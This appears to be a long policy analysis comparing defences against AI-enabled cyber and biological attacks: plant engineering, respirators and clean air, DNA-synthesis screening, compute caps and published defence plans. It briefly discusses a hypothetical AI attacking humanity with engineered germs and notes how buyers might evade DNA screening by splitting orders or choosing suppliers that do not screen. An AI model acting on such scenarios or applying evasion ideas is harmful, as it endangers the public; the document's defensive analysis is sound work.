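The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that the stores' central controllers were connected to the internet so that contractors could monitor temperatures remotely. The attackers used the controllers to start long defrost cycles, which warm the equipment to melt ice. One store manager, quoted in ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the stock room flooded at 4 a.m. The cold room had reached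 50°C and set off the sprinklers. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports that Paris prosecutors said the attack had also started fires.

There is no public evidence that AI agents took part, and investigators have not confirmed how the attackers got in. The attack may not have taken much skill. The security engineer Kevin Tellier says in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of the controllers, said most of the affected ones were old models that no longer got security updates. Their owners could still have taken them off the public internet, which France's cyber response agency advised after the attack.

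An abler attacker could have done more damage by falsifying the temperature readings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* describes research from August 2026 showing that a compromised Danfoss controller could switch off the cooling while reporting false temperatures. A scan that month found 3,726 controllers of this type open to the internet. In October, at least one store manager learned of the problem because a monitoring team saw the temperatures rise, which false readings would have hidden.

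A switch that cuts the power to the defrost heater when the air reaches, say, 10°C would have kept the rooms from getting anywhere near 50°C. It wouldn't have saved all the food, because the attackers could still have turned off the cooling. To protect against that, a store would need a separate thermometer with its own alarm, and someone to respond to it. The sprinklers, which are also a safety device triggered by heat, worked as intended and flooded the stock room.

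Recovery again depended on people, because technicians had to inspect and restore the systems store by store. If 50 technicians could each restore three stores a day, 700 stores would take almost five days. One manager in Normandy had his equipment running again the same day and lost €3,000 of food, while two stores in Alsace lost €270,000 between them.

### Starting from the worst outcome

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, concluded after years of closing security flaws in energy systems that nobody could close them all. They developed a method called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, or CCE, which assumes that a skilled attacker will get in. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, describes its four steps:

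1. Choose the few events that must never happen.
2. Map the equipment, software and suppliers on which those events depend.
3. Work out how an attacker would cause each event and what information the attacker would need.
4. Remove or break the digital path.

The event to prevent at the boiler is an explosion. The map shows that one workstation can reprogram both the ordinary controller and the safety controller, so an attacker who reaches it can keep the burner on and disable the shutdown. The engineers could guard the workstation better, but a relief valve that can vent steam as fast as the burner makes it at full power prevents the explosion whatever the computers do. If the burner makes two tons of steam an hour and the valve can vent only one and a half, the pressure keeps rising.

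Ordinary safety analysis can miss this problem because it deals mainly with accidents. If the controller and the safety controller each fail independently on one day in 1,000, they fail together on one day in a million. An attacker who reprograms both makes them fail on the same day. In a 2025 report, Idaho National Laboratory says that traditional hazard analysis often falls short on cyber threats and proposes adding deliberate attacks like this to it.

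The first published pilot was with Florida Power and Light, a large electric utility. The laboratory's team planned an attack on the company's systems, then found engineering changes that would stop it from spreading through the whole network. Oberhaus reports that the trial changed how the company ran its digital systems. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* mentions another pilot, on a "national security platform". In a later project with a natural gas company, the team looked for ways an attacker could cut the supply to power stations. It narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection.

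These accounts come from the laboratory or repeat its description, and none gives a measured result, such as how well a hired attacker did before and after the changes. The best evidence for the method is the physics of the devices it recommends. Engineers have to rely on judgment to pick the right events and find every path to them, and an abler attacker may think of a path they missed.

The method is also expensive. It began in 2016 with $300,000 and has received more than $40 million in federal money since 2018, for more than 35 training and security projects. That is roughly $1 million per project, though some of the money presumably went into developing the method, and the figure excludes the cost of the companies' staff. Peterson (2021) estimates that a full project takes a laboratory team and the owner's staff six to twelve months, which he says government bodies and the most critical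 private operators can afford but few others could. The laboratory now also trains companies to do the work themselves and has licensed the method to 11 firms.

A plant-by-plant study would never include a supermarket, since no single store matters enough. Yet Langner warned in 2013 that attackers would look for standard equipment they could hit in many places at once. One power station is of little use to them, he wrote, but several at the same time could bring down a grid. A plant-by-plant study can overlook this danger because each owner sees only its own plant. Manufacturers are better placed to deal with it. If they build a heat cut-off into every new refrigeration unit, stores get the protection without having to hire anyone, though existing units won't have it until someone replaces or refits them.

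## Trials and policy records: physical barriers and supply controls

A cut-off switch on a refrigeration unit responds to heat, whoever caused it. An air filter responds to the size of a particle, and airborne germs are particles or travel on them, so a germ's genes make no difference to the filter. Vaccines and most tests, by contrast, are designed for a germ that scientists have already identified. The first Western Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization, a record.

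### Why a filter works on an unknown germ

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face so the wearer breathes through a filter. The filter's fibers catch large particles, which are too heavy to follow the air around the fibers, and very small ones, which jitter until they hit a fiber. Particles of 0.1 to 0.3 thousandths of a millimeter are the hardest to catch. US regulators test respirators with salt particles close to this size, and an N95, the common American grade, must stop at least 95% of them. It should therefore stop at least as large a share of germs carried on larger or smaller particles.

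In *Performance of N95 respirators* (1998), Qian, Willeke and colleagues tested models from several manufacturers. Every model stopped at least 95% of salt particles of the size hardest to filter, about 99.5% of somewhat larger ones, and at least 99.5% of bacteria similar in size and shape to those that cause tuberculosis.

Germicidal ultraviolet light works on unknown germs because it damages genetic material and proteins, which every known germ needs. Some germs withstand more light than others, so a lamp's effect varies more from germ to germ than a filter's does.

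In the notation ε + δ(*c*), an N95 has an ε of at most 0.05 for any airborne germ. The rest of the risk comes from poor fit, shortages and people who don't wear one. An attacker can get more people to go without by spreading a germ that causes no symptoms at first, since people put on respirators only when they know there is a reason to. Continuous air cleaning needs no warning, but it depends on working fans. Networked controllers run the fans in many large buildings, and an attacker could switch the fans off much as attackers did with the French supermarkets' cooling.

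### Respirators in hospitals

Randomized trials have mostly compared N95s with looser medical masks, and their results look much weaker than laboratory results. The largest American trial, *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel* (Radonovich, Simberkoff and colleagues, 2019), enrolled 2,862 health workers over four flu seasons, who wore their assigned mask or respirator near patients with respiratory illness. Workers caught confirmed flu in 8.2% of worker-seasons (one worker followed for one season) with N95s and 7.2% with medical masks, a difference that could be chance.

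The trial tested a policy, and the filter was only one part of it. About 65% of workers in each group said they always wore what they had been given, and about a quarter said they sometimes did. Workers were also exposed to flu at home and in shops, where the trial didn't ask them to wear anything.

Suppose a well-fitted respirator blocks 90% of the virus and a medical mask blocks half. Suppose also that workers catch 20% of their flu from patients and wear either one for 80% of that exposure. Out of 100 infections without protection, the respirator prevents 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 14, and the mask prevents 8. The respirator group would have only about 7% fewer infections than the mask group. With about 200 infections in each group, chance alone could easily move the comparison by 20%, so the trial couldn't have detected the difference.

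Two other trials are consistent with this explanation. *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Three Options for N95 Respirators and Medical Masks in Health Workers* (MacIntyre, Wang and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,669 hospital workers in Beijing.

| Policy | Workers who developed a respiratory illness |
|---|---|
| Medical mask for the whole shift | 17.1% |
| N95 only in high-risk situations | 11.8% |
| N95 for the whole shift | 7.2% |

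This trial found no clear difference in confirmed flu, which was rare. It counted illnesses by their symptoms, which people can misjudge when they know what they are wearing. In *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers* (2022), Loeb, Bartholomew and colleagues found Covid-19 in 9.3% of the N95 group and 10.5% of the medical mask group. With only about 100 cases, the result is compatible with medical masks being somewhat better or much worse than N95s.

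A hospital in Cambridge, England, switched the staff of its Covid-19 wards from surgical masks to FFP3 respirators, a strict European grade. *Efficacy of FFP3 respirators for prevention of SARS-CoV-2 infection in healthcare workers* (Ferris et al., 2021) estimated infections caught on the ward separately from those caught elsewhere, and found that the switch prevented 52% to 100% of the ward infections. The hospital didn't assign the respirators at random, so other changes at the time may explain some of the fall in infections.

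The evidence suggests that respirators protect people well while they wear them, but that wearing them only near known patients does little to reduce a worker's total risk of catching flu. In a severe pandemic, people would have much stronger reasons to keep them on everywhere, but no trial has tested that.

### Ultraviolet light and filtered rooms

Exposure outside the treated rooms also complicates trials of ultraviolet light. In the 1930s and 1940s, the engineer William Wells and his colleagues installed lamps high on the walls of classrooms near Philadelphia to disinfect the air above the children's heads. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of the susceptible children in the treated classrooms caught measles, compared with about 54% in the others. Later school trials in New York State and in Southall, England, found little effect. Many of the children in those trials also met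 on school buses or outside school, where there were no lamps.

In *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* (2009), Escombe, Moore and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to groups of about 300 guinea pigs. When the ward's ultraviolet lamps were off, 35% of the animals became infected, compared with 9.5% when they were on. Since the animals, unlike people, had no other source of infection, the difference measures how well the lamps cleaned the air.

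Conventional ultraviolet lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so they have to shine above people's heads. A newer kind, far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates living tissue and could light a whole occupied room. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) sprayed bacteria continuously into the air of a room-sized chamber and found that five far-UVC lamps cut the number of live bacteria by 98.4% (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*).

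Two recent trials in Australian homes for older people found smaller effects. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge and colleagues, 2025) switched conventional lamps on and off in the shared areas of four homes. Residents had about 9% fewer respiratory infections with the lamps on, but this could be chance. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (2024) tested portable filters in the bedrooms of 135 residents. The odds of infection were 43% lower with the filters, but the trial was so small that this could also be chance.

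Neither result shows that the equipment failed, because lamps in a dining room do nothing about a nurse who coughs while helping someone dress, and a bedroom filter doesn't help at lunch. But a buyer needs to know how many infections the lamps prevent, and the trials leave that uncertain. The blogger oliviahelens, who works on biosecurity policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the US health department to pay for large trials of far-UVC and of glycol vapors, which kill germs in the air. Trials that treat only some of the places where people meet will probably keep producing small effects, so new ones should cover whole communities as far as possible.

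### Could spread fall 10 to 20 times?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with engineered germs. He estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, early testing by a factor of 3 and stronger airway immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined reduction of "perhaps 10-20x". He gives these numbers as rough illustrations and cites no measurements for them.

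A disease's basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If defenses prevent some share of those infections, the new number is

R = R0 × (1 − reduction).

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Buterin's factors multiply to 18, a 94.4% reduction. Estimates of R0 for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would bring that to between 0.7 and 1, which supports his claim that measles could no longer spread. A tenfold cut, the low end of his own range, would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread among people without immunity.

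Of the three factors, better air has the most evidence. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno, Ricolfi et al., 2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found about 74% less Covid-19 transmission in those with mechanical ventilation, close to Buterin's factor of 4. Schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways, and the study covers only spread within classrooms. If half of all spread happens in homes and other places without cleaner air, a fourfold cut in the rest lowers the total by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6, and even perfectly clean air in the treated places would only halve it.

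Cleaner air also reduces the risk of infection by a smaller proportion when a germ is very contagious. In the standard model of infection in a shared room, a person's chance of infection is 1 − e^(−*D*), where *D* is the dose inhaled relative to the dose needed to infect. Four times as much clean air cuts *D* to a quarter. If *D* was 0.2, the chance falls from 18% to 5%, almost fourfold. If *D* was 3, it falls from 95% to 53%, less than twofold. A more capable designer of germs could therefore weaken the protection even if the filter still removed the same share of germs from the air.

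The sensors Buterin has in mind would detect an infection within hours without anyone taking a test, but he describes them as still under development. Early testing has been measured only with tests that people have to take. In autumn 2020 Slovakia tested most of its population for Covid-19 with rapid tests and told those who tested positive, and their households, to stay home. *The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia* (Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort et al., 2021) reports that the share of people infected fell by 58% within a week in the counties tested twice, a factor of about 2.4, though the country also had other restrictions at the time. The Slovak tests were made for a known virus. A sensor for any germ would have to read whatever genetic material it found, and people would have to isolate when it raised an alarm.

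No study has directly measured a reduction in spread from stronger airway immunity. The closest large trial tested BCG, an old tuberculosis vaccine that seemed to strengthen immunity to other infections as well. *Randomized Trial of BCG Vaccine to Protect against Covid-19 in Health Care Workers* (Pittet, Messina and colleagues, 2023) followed nearly 4,000 people and found symptomatic Covid-19 in 14.7% of those who got BCG and 12.3% of those who got a placebo. BCG is injected into the arm, so a treatment aimed at the nose and throat might do better.

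The table compares Buterin's figures with a more cautious combination, which multiplies 1.6 for air by 2.4 for testing and leaves out immunity, giving about 3.8.

| Disease | R0 | R after a cut of 3.8 times | After 10 times | After 18 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, original strain | About 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Measles | About 15 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A cut as large as the cautious figures would have stopped the original Covid-19 strain but not measles. Those figures are based on the assumption that the measures are independent and in use everywhere. Buterin's 18-fold cut is therefore conceivable, but nobody has demonstrated it. The figures also exclude respirators, which could make the cut much larger if people wore them in all shared spaces.

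His main argument doesn't depend on the full cut. He argues that an AI in a strong position might not attack at all if the attack was likely to fail in part. He adds that the defenses must be under local control, safe from hacking, and in the hands of people who still want to defend themselves.

### What clean air doesn't stop

Cleaner air does little against germs that spread through food, water, insects, sex or touch. It also does little for two people talking face to face, because they breathe in each other's breath before a filter or lamp can act on it. Outdoors, buildings' air systems don't help, but respirators do.

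Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so R doesn't apply to it. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the 2001 anthrax letters caused 22 infections and five deaths in the US, and that cleaning the contaminated postal buildings cost more than $200 million. Half of the infections were in the skin, which a respirator doesn't protect.

An attacker can also target crops or livestock. The same article warns that a disease of either could ruin farmers and halt India's exports. Cleaning indoor air would not protect crops in fields.

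Buterin says his argument doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. Mirror life means bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made them, but scientists worry that immune systems might fail to recognize them and that they might grow unchecked in soil and water. Filters would catch mirror bacteria in the air, but people could be exposed to them in too many other ways for clean air to be enough.

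### Cutting off a drug's ingredients

Filters act after somebody has released a germ, while supply controls are meant to act earlier, by keeping attackers from getting what they need. Governments have used supply controls against illegal drugs for decades, and the American campaign against methamphetamine is one of the best-measured cases.

In May 1995 US authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursors, or starting chemicals, used to make methamphetamine in the country. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Dobkin and Nicosia measured the effects, mainly with data from California.

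| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Use among people arrested | Fell 55% | Largely temporary |

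Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in violent or property crime. Even so, few police actions have disrupted an illegal market so sharply. The disruption was temporary because other suppliers could still sell the chemicals after the shutdown, and producers had strong reasons to find those suppliers.

Later rules put medicines containing the precursors behind pharmacy counters. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (2014), Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found that these rules cut the number of small American laboratories by 36% but had no detectable effect on methamphetamine use. Large producers in Mexico replaced the lost supply. When Mexico banned the same precursors, the producers switched to different starting chemicals. By the late 2010s, US authorities were reporting average methamphetamine purity above 90%.

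The drug trade is a hard test for a supply control because it has many customers and makes a profit every day. A terrorist group has less money and less practice, and might give up after a failed purchase that a drug gang would treat as routine. But an attacker with a contagious germ could do all their damage with a handful of successes, which the drug trade can't, so a control that halves the supply for a few months is more useful against drugs than against such an attack.

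### Uranium and plutonium

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for supply controls because only a few heavy isotopes, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a practical bomb. A chemist can often make the same drug from different ingredients, but no chemical process turns ordinary material into these isotopes. Producing them takes a reactor or a large enrichment plant.

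Restricting knowledge protects much less than restricting fissile material. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which young physicists with no weapons background tried to design a nuclear bomb from public information. In about three years, they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Even an AI that could do the same work in an afternoon would still need fissile material to build the bomb.

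Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2020, down from more than 50 in the early 1990s, which leaves fewer places to guard.

The control on fissile material has held well against people without state backing, but Pakistan and North Korea made their own despite it. Newer enrichment plants are also smaller and easier to hide than those of the 1940s. Helen Toner's comparison, in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, describes a supply control whose physical requirement is weakening. The real amount hasn't shrunk much, because it depends on the properties of the nucleus. An abler adversary can still improve the process for making the material, which slowly weakens the control.

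### Who has to screen DNA orders

DNA is much more like a drug's ingredients than like uranium. Its building blocks are ordinary chemicals, living cells copy it easily, and its danger depends on the order of its letters. A supplier therefore has to check the sequence, and its software's ability to recognize a redesigned protein matters only if the supplier is required to use that software.

For most of its history, screening of DNA orders was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how private companies began to guard against misuse after researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and had screening software by the middle of that decade. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, describes how a company that skips screening can win business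 from those that don't, because screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. The problem is real, though Gammack has a commercial interest in binding his competitors to the same costs.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a weaker 2024 framework with a policy that has penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and test the screeners with mock attacks. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count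 against the whole institution.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is stronger than screening the buyer once because it applies to each use of the machine.

Europe has nothing comparable in force.

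| Place | Who must screen, as of November 2026 | What is left out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists, in stages until October 2027 | Privately funded buyers, and machines already sold |
| European Union | Nobody under EU-wide law; a proposed Biotech Act would add biosecurity safeguards | All orders, unless the supplier chooses to screen |
| United Kingdom | Nobody; the government published guidance in 2024 | All orders, unless the supplier chooses to screen |

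The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, the law would add biosecurity safeguards while speeding up approvals, but full negotiations hadn't begun by the middle of 2026. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that an Austrian parliamentary committee was still discussing the proposal on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* says that British ministers are considering a legal duty to screen, possibly by amending existing law. It adds that British rules would have limited effect unless other major centers of gene synthesis adopt them too.

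The American rule may lead to more screening than it requires. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for selling to the US market could lead foreign suppliers to screen as well. Suppliers that sell to both federal grantees and private customers may find it easiest to screen everyone. But NTI notes that they don't have to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

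The experts quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, welcome the policy but list more gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says some of its wording is vague and could let a buyer spread a purchase over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the many benchtop machines already in use stay outside the rules, because the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts NIST will get enough money for the work it must do in a short time. A future president can also revise the policy.

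Bills in both houses of Congress would close the largest gap. The Senate version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Such a law would cover machines already sold only if Congress wrote that into it, and it wouldn't bind foreign suppliers that sell to foreign buyers.

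Partial screening protects better when attackers don't know which suppliers don't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, by Monrad, Janika and Tessa of the funding organization Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screen and 90% of those catch a given order, 72% of suppliers would stop it. A buyer who picks suppliers at random would get through 28% of the time on the first attempt and 81% of the time within five. If the first flagged order brings an investigation, the chance stays close to 28%. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen would succeed at once, so the funders also want policies that leave attackers unsure where to go. That part of the plan relies on the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against, and a leaked list of suppliers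 that don't screen could undo it.

### When attackers find a substitute

Stricter enforcement of a supply control adds nothing once the best substitute is cheaper than the controlled route. In the methamphetamine market, the substitute cost only a little more than the old price. For uranium, the substitute is a national nuclear program.

Gronvall raises this objection to DNA screening, saying that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Most would-be attackers lack the skill to do this, which is part of why screening is useful. AI could reduce that protection by teaching people to use a known substitute for synthesis or by finding a new one.

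Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. oliviahelens reports that a test using models from mid-2025 found no significant effect, but that newer models have kept improving on every biology benchmark, including those for troubleshooting experiments. She also argues that AI that spreads knowledge speeds up attackers more than defenders, because attacks depend more on knowledge while defenses depend more on factories and equipment.

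The evidence that AI can find substitutes is clearer, though it comes from harmless work. In *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2018), chemists who didn't know the source rated a program's routes to various molecules about as highly as published ones. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein. The cost of ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

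Searches of this kind speed up a step that took drug producers months of trial and error. Regulators can run them too and add the likeliest substitutes to the controlled list before anyone uses them, but each addition burdens more honest buyers, and common chemicals have too many ordinary uses for a government to restrict them all. Controls on a physical bottleneck, such as enriched uranium, avoid this problem because physics allows few substitutes. For DNA the nearest equivalent is the machine that makes it, so the benchtop synthesizers already in private laboratories matter more than one would expect from their number.

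## Expert proposals: what a delay should pay for first

Buying back old DNA synthesizers, refitting freezers and rewriting software all take years. The longer a country can delay AI progress, the more of this work it can finish before more capable attackers arrive.

### How long a compute cap could last

A compute cap has to fall as training methods improve. Suppose that inspectors can no longer enforce it once it has fallen a thousandfold. The figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how small a computer inspectors could keep track of. If the computation needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of *g* each year, the cap lasts

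*T* = ln 1000 / ln *g* years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated *g* by putting 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. They assume that a model's ability is *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training computation and *b* measures the quality of its training methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got 0.168 on average. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. For the models with the best methods at each date, *g* was about 9.

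MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its researcher used models from 2023 to 2025 to find the least computation that had trained a model to each level of ability by each date. The median reduction across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgment was about 60-fold. The researcher expects about 20-fold for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

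An older estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others. Its data end in 2023 and mainly cover pre-training, the first stage of training, so they miss later methods that teach models to reason step by step.

| Yearly improvement *g* | Source | Years until the cap has fallen a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 paper | 6.3 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 3.9 |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 3.1 |
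| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 |

Progress under a cap might be slower than any of these rates except the first. Small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, which a cap would stop companies from training. Researchers might also have less computation for experiments. But recent models get part of their ability from computation used when they run, which a limit on training wouldn't restrict.

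A cap on training computation that was never lowered would slow AI progress but not stop it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training computation held fixed, they would still improve by about 0.3 units a year, so the same improvement would take nearly two years instead of one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for companies to improve their models more slowly, not for a falling cap. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope for "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". A year or two is close to the shortest time in the table. He would use it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, and not for protecting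 hospitals or power stations.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks this leaves too little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Since the US isn't that far ahead of China, he expects such a delay would need an international agreement.

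### Eight defenses side by side

| Defense | Time to deploy | Useful life against abler attackers | Main assumption | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Weeks to months | Each fix lasts, but the lead over attackers has to be won again every time | Owners install fixes before attackers use the flaw | $104 million from Anthropic for Project Glasswing, mostly as credits | IAPS, CSIS |
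| AI detection and monitoring | Months | Nobody has measured it; it ends when attackers learn to look normal | An attack differs from ordinary activity | Running a strong model on every system, every year | CSIS, Withers |
| DNA screening | About a year under the US rule | Years, fewer as protein design improves | Every supplier screens | Falls on suppliers, who also lose orders | The US policy, Wittmann's tests, Gammack |
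| Respirator stocks | Months, if factories have room | Any airborne germ | People wear them | Purchase, storage and replacement | Qian's filter tests, Leicht and Phillips-Robins |
| Mechanical limits in plants | Six to twelve months for a full study of one site | As long as the device works | Engineers chose the right events to prevent | Roughly $1 million a project | Peterson, Oberhaus |
| Rewriting in memory-safe languages | Six years for Android's new code | No end in sight for the errors that the language rules out | The exempt code is small and sound | Programmers' time, less of it as AI improves | Google's Android record, IAPS |
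| AI-written proofs | Five years for DARPA's aircraft, before AI wrote proofs | seL4's proofs have held since 2009 | The specification says what its owner meant | Experts' time to write and check specifications | The HACMS program, seL4's developers |
| Clean air | Years | Any airborne germ, though very contagious ones weaken it | People catch the germ in treated rooms | Equipment and power in every shared building | The Italian classroom study, Kokotajlo's discussion with Tom Davidson |

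The defenses that take longest to build tend to last longest. Respirators are the main exception, because a government can buy them quickly and they also work against new germs. They age in storage, so somebody has to replace them every few years.

AI may greatly speed up the rewriting of old code, since a model can translate a program into a safer language and then compare how the old and new versions behave on the same inputs. Checking the result will probably take longer than writing it. If a reviewer can read 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year, 10 million lines take 33 reviewer-years. The checking matters because more than 10% of AI-generated code introduces new flaws, according to experts cited in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

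When a program is proved to meet its specification, reviewers have to read little more than the specification. If the specification is a tenth as long as the program, the same reviewers need about three years instead of 33. This is a good reason to pay for proofs as well as translation for critical code.

### What the published plans choose

Most plans for computer security begin with patching. CSIS wants every organization that uses software to strengthen its defenses within the next few months, then install AI systems that continuously watch for attacks and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. It asks Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It warns of severe vulnerability until these systems are in place, and says the best results so far come from pilots and controlled tests.

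On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an appeal with much the same priorities. According to Coker, the companies see a "narrowing window" before AI attacks put public services at severe risk. They ask organizations to fix their most dangerous flaws and upgrade or replace old systems, security firms to build AI into their products, governments to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI, and AI companies to provide the models. Replacing old systems is the only item that could lead to something more lasting than faster detection and repair. The signatories sell many of the other items, which gives them a reason to prefer this advice but doesn't make it wrong.

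Withers sets seven priorities for US policy. The first is to step up existing cybersecurity efforts, and the second is research on AI that helps defenders more than attackers. The other five cover testing models, export controls, liability, the security of AI companies and international norms, so the plan gives little guidance on which defenses to build.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends funding the public databases of software flaws for now, since they have been short of money. It also recommends paying bounties, as Germany does, both to people who find flaws in open-source programs and to the maintainers who fix them. Another near-term proposal is to extend early access to strong models to companies such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and water plants and which don't appear among Glasswing's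 known members. But the paper calls preventing flaws during development "the most effective long-term intervention", because one fix by the developer protects thousands of users without any effort on their part. It proposes grants for rewriting open-source programs in safer languages, and rules requiring federal contractors to sell only software that meets secure design standards.

Plans that cover biology put more emphasis on projects that take a long time. Besides screening and protective equipment, Toner suggests medicines that work on many germs, such as a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly expand production. She also suggests plans for economic recovery after a major cyberattack.

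Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, come closest to a rule for choosing what to do first. They write that a few weeks of early access to Mythos Preview may have been enough for software companies, because they could patch their own code. Vaccines, resilient buildings and stocks of equipment take a long time to prepare, so a government that waits to start until an AI model has dangerous biological capabilities will be late. They want synthesis screening, surveillance for new germs and stockpiles in place beforehand.

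Vitalik Buterin goes furthest toward lasting defenses. He wants more defenses that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". He proposes cleaner air, software with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and chips whose buyers can verify how they work. He expects developers with good AI tools to eventually find every serious flaw before they release a program, which would favor defense in the long run. He also thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow risky AI, and points out that inspectors would need much of the same chip technology to enforce it. Funding verifiable chips could therefore also lengthen the delay.

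### The case for starting with lasting defenses

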